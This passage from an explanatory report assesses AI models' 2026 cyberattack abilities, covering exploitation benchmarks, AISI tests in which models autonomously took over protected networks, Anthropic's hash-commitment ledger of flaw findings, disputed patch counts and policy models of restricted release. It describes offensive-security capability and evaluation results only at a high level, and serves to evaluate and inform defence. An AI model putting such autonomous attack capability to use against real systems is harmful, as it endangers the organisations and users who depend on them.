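David and Gervais did not have Mythos Preview, and nobody knows how it would have done within the same 15 minutes. Their results show that these flaws were hard for GPT-5.5 to find quickly, even in the right file, but not how much of Anthropic's success came from a better model and how much from a longer search. The study also gives no false-alarm rate, because every file contained a known flaw. The models submitted 53 suspected flaws in all, and some that did not match the answer key could be real flaws that nobody had reported.

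### When the model has to search a whole project

The strongest evidence that a cheaper model can also do the searching comes from Code-Augur, which pairs a language model with a fuzzer. When Luo and colleagues ran it with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find the wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had originally reported.

Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 on OpenBSD, but that sum covered a thousand runs, most of which did not find the main flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, which is a closer comparison to the $1.39. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The same caution applies to the $1.39, because Luo and colleagues chose a flaw that they knew existed and do not say how many attempts it took or whether they tried any other flaws that Mythos had found.

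One success is still enough to show that at least some of Mythos's discoveries did not require Mythos. It does not show how many.

Luo and colleagues ran larger tests, which give a better idea of how often such a system finds a particular flaw. They collected 24 recently disclosed flaws in open-source projects. Code-Augur found 9 of them with DeepSeek and 8 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Code found 10 with Sonnet. But Code-Augur also found flaws in the same projects that were not on the list, 40 with DeepSeek and 50 with Sonnet.

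A system can therefore miss most of the flaws on a list and still find plenty of real ones. Any test of whether another model can rediscover flaws found by Mythos leaves out the flaws that Mythos missed. A fairer comparison would also test Mythos on the flaws that Code-Augur found.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

None of these rediscovery tests required the model to build a full attack, which is where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest. Fort did ask his models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. He described the system's defences and told them that the attack code was more than 1,000 bytes long, while the flaw left room for only about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this problem by sending the code in pieces over 15 messages. None of Fort's models proposed this, although several suggested other approaches, such as a much shorter attack. Fort did not run any of them, so nobody knows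 whether they would have worked.

ExploitBench tests the same skill with working code. It gives a model a description of each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far the model gets, from limited control of memory to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 on it in the spring.

On AISI's expert-level tasks, however, the two models had scored about the same, with a gap The Decoder describes as within the margin of error. Some commentators took this as proof that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% in that comparison, while AISI had first reported 73%. AISI may have changed the tasks or run them again.

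Epoch AI says the models seemed so close partly because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview rather than the one partners received. On The Last Ones, for example, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's May results. The early version also finished 3, while the newer one finished 6. With only ten attempts each, some of that gap could be luck.

The other reason is that many of the tests had become too easy to show which model was better, because both got nearly everything right. AISI estimates that six of its individual tasks would each take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process.

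To get around this, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These estimates are rough, with plausible ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5. Some of the scores come from the developers' own reports, including scores on a test that Anthropic created. But Mythos Preview also made large gains on tests that Anthropic did not run, such as AISI's networks.

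Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advance in finding them is much less certain. No public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Glasswing partners reported far more flaws after they got access, but they also had free credits from Anthropic, so some of the increase may reflect more searching.

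### Newer models

Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation ended in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched its ExploitBench score. Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched that month, improved only modestly on Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios built by the security company Irregular. Mythos Preview finished 29.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%.

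Open-weight models were still well behind the leading models in cyberattack ability in the summer. In July, the British and American governments' testing institutes examined Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Fort's finding that small models could explain a flaw therefore did not mean that open models could match the leaders at attacking.

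Meanwhile, AISI built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help and by routes AISI had not planned. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June, never succeeded.

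GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. In April, Mythos Preview had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, against a weaker target. But a mistake in the setup had given Astra a head start, and there was still no security team watching the network. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the result does not show what ordinary customers can do. The result nevertheless led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

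A week later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the successor to Kimi K3 with Anthropic's June model on three new networks, which were also better protected than The Last Ones. The two models performed about equally well. Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights, so anyone can now download a model that matches Mythos 5 on these tests. By December, attackers and defenders had substitutes for whatever abilities only Mythos Preview had in April.

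Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, presumably Zero Energy, which the two Astra models had solved. That puts OpenAI's newest models well ahead of Mythos 5, but not necessarily ahead of the stronger models Anthropic had by then.

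## Checking claims whose details are kept secret

In April 2026, Anthropic could show the public almost none of the thousands of serious flaws it had announced because, according to Carlini and colleagues, over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Although an honest company has to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, a company that had found nothing could give the same reason for secrecy.

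Carlini and colleagues accepted that this secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, and they offered two partial remedies. First, they extrapolated from the 198 reports that contractors had checked. If contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings as often for the remaining reports, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. But Anthropic had sent the contractors the findings it considered most severe, so those reports were not representative of the rest. Second, Carlini and colleagues published short fingerprints of 15 secret documents and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

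### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a document of any length into a fixed-length string, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to find two documents with the same hash. Publishing a document's hash therefore ties the publisher to that document without revealing it, a technique called a *hash commitment*.

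Anthropic opened a public ledger of such commitments in May. It uses SHA-3-512, a standard function whose hashes are 512 bits long. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Anthropic writes up the finding as a file in a fixed format. The file names the project and the exact version of the code, and gives the flaw's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It also includes a separate hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw.
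2. Anthropic calculates the file's hash and lists it in the ledger. Until it has told the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date.
3. After sending the report, Anthropic adds its status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
4. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw and publishes the file.
5. Anyone can download the file, calculate its hash and compare the result with the one in the ledger.

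The file's format has to be fixed because a stray space would change the hash. The file also has to be hard to guess. If it contained only a project's name, an outsider could hash the name of every well-known project and see which one matched, but nobody can guess a full technical report word for word.

The last step takes seconds with free software. If the hashes match, Anthropic had written exactly that text by the time the hash was published, so it cannot have taken the finding from an advisory someone else released later.

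### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash does not show that the flaw is real, serious or new. Carlini and colleagues admit in a footnote that the files behind their April hashes "could be empty". A reader could rule out an empty file, because its hash is well known, but could not tell the hash of a page of nonsense from that of a real report. Once the file is public, an expert can follow the steps and see whether the program fails. A maintainer's decision to write a patch suggests that the flaw was worth fixing, and earlier bug reports may show that somebody else had already found it.

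To date a finding, an outsider can rely only on the day its hash first appeared in public. In May, Anthropic (2026) stated on its dashboard that a finding's commitment date could be proved without revealing its content, but by November the wording was more cautious. The listed date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day anyone calculated or published the hash. This gap matters because Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the first update came about three months after the May 22 launch. If Anthropic had dated a finding June 1 and first listed it in that update, the hash could not show that the company knew of the flaw in June.

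The commitment adds almost nothing for the FreeBSD flaw that Carlini found in March. FreeBSD had published the flaw about two months before the ledger existed, and its advisory is much better evidence of who found it.

A company could also commit to many guesses and later reveal only the good ones. The ledger partly guards against this, since Anthropic never removes a hash and outsiders can count the withdrawn entries. However, Anthropic never reveals the content of an entry it withdraws before the reveal. The finding may have been a mistake or an already known flaw. It may also be sound, because when Anthropic edits a report, the new text gets a new hash and the old entry counts as withdrawn. By November 2 Anthropic had withdrawn 419 of 7,349 entries, or about 6%, so even if all of them were mistakes, they would not discredit the rest.

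The larger gap is that the ledger lists only findings Anthropic has reported or plans to report. About 30,000 others had no public hash, so anyone who wanted to check them later would have nothing to check them against.

### The figures of November 2

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives running totals for open-source flaws found by Mythos Preview and its other Claude models. As of November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are suspected flaws that may not have been checked. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. Of those findings, 1,862 had been through a firm's review. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without that review and may include false positives. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws.

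These totals allow many percentages, and some mean much more than others:

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed out of reviewed | 94.2% | How often the firms judged a finding real, among those chosen for review |
| Reviewed out of candidates | 16.8% | How much of the models' output the firms had checked |
| Sent directly out of reported | 63.4% | How many reports reached maintainers without a firm's review |
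| Patched out of reported | 12.4% | How many reports had led to a patch so far |
| Patched out of candidates | 1.7% | Very little, because maintainers had not heard of most candidates |

The 94.2% applies only to the reviewed findings, not to all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic puts findings that look critical or high-severity first in the queue for review, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The rate is also defined generously, since it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for instance, an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of true positives only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slow to arrive. The reviewing firms work for Anthropic, which makes them less independent than a government institute, but they did reproduce each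 issue themselves.

The 12.4% figure is fair for a narrower question, but it understates the share of reports that will eventually lead to a patch. On May 22 the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, so more than two-thirds of the reports counted in November were less than six months old, and many were much newer than that.

Comparing totals from different months is also risky, because Anthropic has corrected them. In early October it said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. In November it put the number at 3,225, which means the October figure was about 50% too high. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting some withdrawn reports and the many that described the same flaws as its other reports.

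Claude's severity ratings are least reliable for the findings it rates critical. Anthropic reports that Claude and the outside firms gave exactly the same rating to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. But Claude rated 302 of these as critical, and the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%. They rated most of the others high, one step lower. If Claude overrated flaws as often in April, the estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws was probably too high.

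Maintainers judged Claude's findings more harshly than the firms did. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic says this is because projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not see when it rates a finding. That is plausible, but the maintainers know the software, so their ratings should still count for more in deciding how alarmed to be.

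### VulnCheck's critique

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and which ones attackers use. He has tracked Glasswing since April to see whether the results match the publicity. His November review for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts the entries in Anthropic's ledger by status. Only 217 were marked fixed, compared with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. He calls this "a staggering failure".

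The dashboard listed 629 patches on the same day, which seems to contradict VulnCheck's count of 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 ledger entries were marked as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported. The 217 fixed entries and the 4,866 reported ones add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The 412 patches missing from VulnCheck's count must therefore be mostly among the entries that the ledger shows only as reported.

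The two numbers may differ because the dashboard and the ledger count fixes at different times. The dashboard counts a patch once a maintainer has released it after receiving the report. To give users time to install the patch, the ledger withholds a flaw's details until the disclosure window closes, which can be well after the patch comes out. If the ledger marks an entry as fixed only when it reveals the flaw, both numbers can be right. The CVE records fit this explanation. Anthropic counted 230 of them but listed fewer than 100, because the rest were not yet published or were for flaws whose windows were still open.

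On this reading, outsiders could inspect 217 of the 629 repairs that Anthropic said had happened, and had to trust Anthropic about the other 412 for the time being. The recent trend also depends on which count is used. Between September and November, VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes, while the dashboard's total rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

VulnCheck also appears to have misread the duplicates. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic recorded the same bug twice. When a flaw turns out to have been known already, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. Garrity treats the duplicates as evidence that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. His September review offers better evidence for this, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

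The duplicates still justify a different criticism. They made up 23% of the ledger, and maintainers had received some of them, so volunteers may have spent time on the same bug twice. They also suggest that the 37,966 candidates include many repeats. Anthropic defines candidates as distinct, but it had missed hundreds of duplicates among the findings it had already reported.

VulnCheck sells help in deciding which flaws matter, so it has a commercial reason to argue that a raw count of new flaws is of little use to companies. But anyone can repeat its arithmetic from the public ledger. Its own count is also more favourable to Anthropic than the headline would lead readers to expect. Using CVE records, Linux code changes and other sources, Garrity found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of entries marked fixed.

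He adds that attackers are known to have used only two of those 442 flaws. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because a flaw that defenders fix in time also goes unused.

Neither count includes most Glasswing partners' work. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's figures and found that part of the critique was valid and part rested on a misreading. It notes that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch. The more than 10,000 serious flaws announced after the programme's first weeks came largely from this less visible work. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that Anthropic was withholding their technical details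 too.

Outsiders can check a partner's results only if the partner publishes them. Mozilla did so for the 271 flaws it fixed in Firefox 150. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. For most other partners, only the total number of flaws is public.

### The reports that curl rejected

In April Anthropic promised to announce in advance any change to its rule that contractors check every report before it goes to a maintainer. By May 22 it had made an exception, sending 1,129 reports directly to maintainers who had asked for them. On October 8 it turned this exception into a service, described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By then its models had produced more than 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed only about 6,000.

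OSS Scanner is a free service that maintainers of important open-source projects can apply to join. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, participating maintainers receive reports as soon as a scan is complete, before any human has reviewed them. The service suits teams that already keep up with their verified reports of serious flaws and want to look for more.

The curl project joined at the end of October. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that an automated email arrived early on November 5 announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The model had rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low, and it listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. Each claimed vulnerability came with a way to reproduce it, and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg thought 45 at once was a lot, but pointed out that curl had asked for the scan and that others with capable tools would probably have found the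 same things.

By the time of VulnCheck's review on November 9, curl had published 34 of the reports. Its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and left nine undecided. The final share of genuine vulnerabilities among the 34 could therefore range from 18%, if the maintainers rejected all nine, to 44%, if they accepted them all.

VulnCheck argues that the curl result casts doubt on the 94.2% rate. The result does show how misleading that rate would be as a forecast for unreviewed reports, but the two numbers measure different things. The outside firms mostly reviewed findings that looked serious, from hundreds of projects. The curl reports were nearly all low-severity, came from one unusually well-examined program and had no human review. Curl's maintainers also applied a stricter test, asking whether a bug was a security problem,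 while the firms asked whether it was real.

A bug can be real without being useful to an attacker. For example, a program might crash when its owner types an absurd value into a settings file, but an attacker who can already edit that file doesn't need the crash. Reports like this would count as successes in Anthropic's 94.2% and as failures in curl's tally. It is unclear how many of the 19 were of this kind, but two weeks before the scan, Stenberg (2026) described AI-made reports to curl in general as "typically accurate and correct", if too wordy, in *ignore the slop*. The maintainers still have to read all of them. Skipping the human review gets real flaws to maintainers sooner, but leaves them to do the reviewing.

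### An attack anyone can run and one nobody can

On July 28 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent it. Mythos Preview had found both. Because neither affected software in use, Anthropic could release full papers for the public to check, though one was much easier to check than the other.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The owner of a secret key signs a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK is meant to resist attacks even by quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review in a contest run by NIST, the American standards institute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure on which HAWK depends. Earlier researchers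 had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but had not shown whether an attacker could find one. The symmetry reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key at HAWK's smallest size from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger keys remain impractical to attack, though they are much weaker than their designers had thought.

Anthropic released attack code that takes a few hours to recover the key for a weakened version of HAWK, which the scheme's designers had published as a challenge. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run such code and see whether it finds the key and signs messages of their choice. They don't need access to Mythos Preview, and they don't have to trust Anthropic.

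The second attack concerned AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. AES scrambles a message by repeating the same operation, ten times in the version studied. Researchers often attack versions with fewer repetitions, or rounds, to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. The model improved on the best previous attack of its type against a seven-round version. That attack builds an enormous table of calculations in advance, then looks up values in it. At one stage an attacker had to try 256 possibilities, and the model found a way to make the lookup give the same answer for all of them. The new calculation is slower, but with some further savings Anthropic estimates an overall gain of 200 to 800 times.

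Nobody can test that estimate by running the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Even at a billion billion messages per second, that would take more than a million years. The claim therefore depends on a written argument, and somebody has to check every step. The model took about a week to devise the attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thought it was still unclear how much faster the attack would be once someone had worked out all the details.

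Green suggests that proofs a computer can check would help with results of this second kind. Even then, a human expert has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one people think it is. He concludes that the need for human checking will limit progress on most such results for some time.

Publication also let readers check the result separately from the account of how the model reached it. Anthropic says each attack cost about $100,000 in computing and the AES attack needed only a few short prompts. It published those prompts and a record of the model's reasoning as it produced the main idea for that attack. Running the HAWK code shows that the attack works, but not how much human help the model had.

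### The weaknesses announced in December

On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI announced discoveries with far greater consequences and much less evidence. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say that their recent tests of unreleased models revealed weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Each company made its discovery independently. The problem lies in the underlying mathematics, so correcting the code that implements it would not help. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

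The statement does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The reason for secrecy is stronger than it was for HAWK, because people are using the affected systems and cannot fix a mathematical weakness with a small patch. They have to replace the algorithm wherever it appears, which can take years.

The public did not have to rely entirely on the two companies. The NSA had referred to the discoveries on December 2. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the newer standards that Monday, which people might easily have confused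 with the discovery, but Whitehouse said the two were unrelated.

His statement addresses two of the questions that a hash leaves open, whether a finding is real and whether it is new. It comes from an agency with expert cryptographers and no stake in either company's sales. It also makes a pure publicity stunt very unlikely, since British and American officials would have had to take part.

The confirmation is limited, however, because Whitehouse did not explain how the agency had established that the discovery was valid. The agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and may have checked the mathematics itself or relied on American experts who had. If it relied on them, both governments' statements rest on a single official assessment. The agency also wants organisations to adopt the newer standards on time, and Whitehouse used the occasion to insist that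 its deadlines were not optional. That aim could influence how officials describe the urgency, though it is no reason to think he was wrong about the mathematics.

The companies' plans are further evidence that they believe what they announced. Both had planned to move to the newer standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Such a move is expensive and disruptive, and neither company would gain much by pretending to believe its announcement.

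The public still cannot check how serious the weaknesses are. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms they affect or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. A weakness could cut the computation an attack needs by a factor of a thousand and still leave it impossible in practice, like the attack on seven-round AES, or it could bring an attack within reach of a wealthy government. Whitehouse expected the weaknesses to remain a matter of national security and did not expect criminals to be able to use them, which suggests the second possibility but does not confirm it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two companies found the same weakness, how much their models did without help, or how promptly they told the government.

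Outsiders could check some of this without helping an attacker. The joint statement includes no hash, but each company could publish one for its technical report now. If the reports came out years later, readers could confirm what each company had known in December 2026. A demonstration would be more convincing. Independent cryptographers could create a key pair, destroy the secret key and ask the company to recover it from the public key, which would prove that the attack worked without revealing the method. But the test would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it is possible only if the attack is practical enough to run.

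Anthropic's policy limits secrecy about ordinary software flaws to 135 days. The December statement gives no date for publishing the details. Britain's timetable allows until the end of 2030 to move even the most important systems to the newer standards, so the companies may have good reason to keep the details secret for years.

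## Whether a head start reaches defenders in time

Keeping a weakness secret, or keeping a model from the public, only gives defenders more time, which is useful if they protect their systems before attackers can do the same work with another model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this condition as a formula.

### The chance that defenders finish first

In Commey's model, a developer gives chosen defenders a dual-use model now and plans to release it to everyone later. Access alone protects nobody. The defenders are safe only when the protection is running on their machines, and they have a real head start only if they get that far before attackers obtain an adequate substitute and before the public release. The chance of this is:

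P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

- P is the probability that defenders finish first.
- μ (mu) is the defenders' deployment rate, which is 1 divided by the average time they need, in years. Defenders who need three months on average have μ = 4.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, calculated in the same way.
- τ (tau) is the length of the window in years, from the defenders' first access to the public release.
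- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The formula assumes that each side's chance of finishing tomorrow stays the same however long it has been trying. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at time t is then e^(−λt), and the defenders' chance of finishing around that moment is proportional to μe^(−μt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the window gives P. The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the defenders' chance of winning a race with no time limit, and the part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

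Suppose attackers need six months on average (λ = 2), defenders need a year (μ = 1), and the window lasts four months (τ = 1/3). The fraction is 1/3 and the part in brackets is about 0.63, so the chance is about 21%. The table compares this case with two ways of improving it, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Case | Defenders finish first | Attackers get a substitute first | Public release comes first |
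|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Window of a year instead of four months | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| Defenders need three months instead of a year | 58% | 29% | 14% |

Tripling the window helps only a little because attackers also get more time. Even a window that never closed would give these defenders a one-in-three chance. Faster defenders do much better within the original four months and would have a two-in-three chance with unlimited time. A developer may therefore protect people better by paying for patches and helping users install them than by delaying the release. Commey suggests tying the end of the window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date.

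Commey gives a bleaker example in which defenders need two years on average, attackers need three months, and a one-year window succeeds about 11% of the time. The developer could truthfully announce that defenders had a year of exclusive access, but most of them would still be unprotected when attackers caught up.

### Whom a restriction delays

The formula covers only defenders who have access to the tool. Many others must look for a substitute, as attackers do. Commey shows that a restriction favours whichever group finds one faster. If a criminal gang needs six months and an excluded hospital needs a year, the gang will on average get one six months earlier.

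This seems to be an argument for releasing the model to everyone, but casual attackers, who have hardly any other way to get such a tool, gain more from release than either group. Commey measures what release adds for each group by the chance that its members would still lack a substitute at a chosen date, multiplied by how useful the model is to them. The figures below use invented waiting times, a date one year ahead and equal usefulness:

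| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Chance that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 6 months | 86% | 14% |
| Defenders without access | 1 year | 63% | 37% |
| Casual attackers | Too long to matter | Near 0% | Near 100% |

Release helps excluded defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps casual attackers most. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many people are in each group and what they do with the model. The harm from a thousand amateurs who each cause minor damage might be smaller or larger than the benefit of protecting one hospital network.

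Release can also help skilled attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's cases, attackers get substitutes for the model four times as fast as defenders do, but the model is five times as useful to attackers, so release adds slightly more to their abilities than to defenders'.

If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, a restriction cannot take it away and can be justified only by the other misuse it prevents, including misuse by casual attackers, and by the lasting harm it avoids. This conclusion is similar to that of the earlier argument about marginal risk, but Commey also considers timing, since this year's restriction can still have some value if a substitute doesn't arrive until next year.

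### Four policies, each of which can win

Commey also builds a larger model that adds up the benefits and harms of four release policies. It includes the harm from casual misuse, the value of having many defenders and the cost of a release that nobody can reverse. Commey runs it on 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and records which policy does best:

| Policy | When it tends to do best | Share of combinations it wins |
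|---|---|---|
| Controlled access with no planned release | Casual misuse would be severe and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | Casual misuse would be fairly high, but wide defensive use is valuable | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | Casual misuse would be moderate | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | Casual misuse would be very low | 6.8% |

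Safeguards help in this model because many casual users won't remove them, even though skilled users can. They also hinder legitimate work, so minimal restrictions are best when there is little misuse to prevent.

The 43.6% depends on which combinations Commey chose to test, and none of the input ranges comes from measurements, so it is not the probability that open weights are the right choice. With narrower input ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time. With wider ranges it wins 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

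The result also depends heavily on inputs other than speed, such as casual misuse. Controlled access comes out ahead in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed of skilled attackers makes a smaller difference, reducing the share of combinations that favor controlled access from 25.3% to 12.9%. People who argue only about how soon attackers will catch up may therefore leave out the larger part of the decision.

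According to Commey, the most consequential structural assumption in the larger model is that open weights always bring more general benefit than controlled access, through privacy, competition and local control. The tests vary the size of that advantage but never reverse it. Readers who doubt the advantage should give less weight to the results in which open policies win.

The assumption of a constant rate matters more for the head-start formula. Under it, attackers with λ = 2 have a 15% chance of finding a substitute in the first month. But they might have almost no chance until a company publishes a strong open-weight model, and then all get it in the same week. If the substitute arrives after exactly six months, the defenders in the starting case would succeed 28% of the time, or 39% with a one-year window, and the faster defenders would succeed 74% of the time. All three figures are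 higher than with a constant rate, but speed still helps much more than a longer window.

The formula also treats protection as a single event. It leaves out patches that do not work, approved users who leak the model, and differences between well-staffed companies and other organisations. If 20 of 100 similar organisations get access and each has a 58% chance of finishing first, only about 12 will use the model to protect themselves in time. Others may still benefit from the patches those 12 publish.

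### How soon attackers get a substitute

Open-weight models offer the best public evidence on λ because attackers can run them without approval. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. AISI's internal tests through most of 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short, single-skill tasks. On simulated networks, where a model must keep a long attack going, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On The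 Last Ones, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in attack skills.

The substitutes were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long attempt to attack a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a similar lag from Epoch AI's index, with Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

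In July AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that month, was the first test of this. NIST reports that Kimi K3 could not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading American models did so for 20 on average. Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, finishing one attempt in ten. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly reports that the model could sustain a long attack much better than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed success on a harder set of problems.

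The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that access limits may have helped to cause this gap. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and an American official had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced attack requests, so training on its answers would have improved Kimi K3's programming but done little for its ability to produce exploits. If so, a filter on a public model stops individual users and also slows the arrival of a substitute. The accusation remains unproved, however, and Moonshot might have put less work into attack skills.

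Any such delay was short for network attacks. In October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by November 4. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes AISI's December comparison of the two models. On a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, which the models had to enter from outside, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none. These are too few attempts to show that either model is better.

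Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, near the short end of the July estimate. It refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42. AISI did not test its ability to develop exploits, the skill in which Kimi K3 had been furthest behind, so attackers may still lack a good open substitute for that work.

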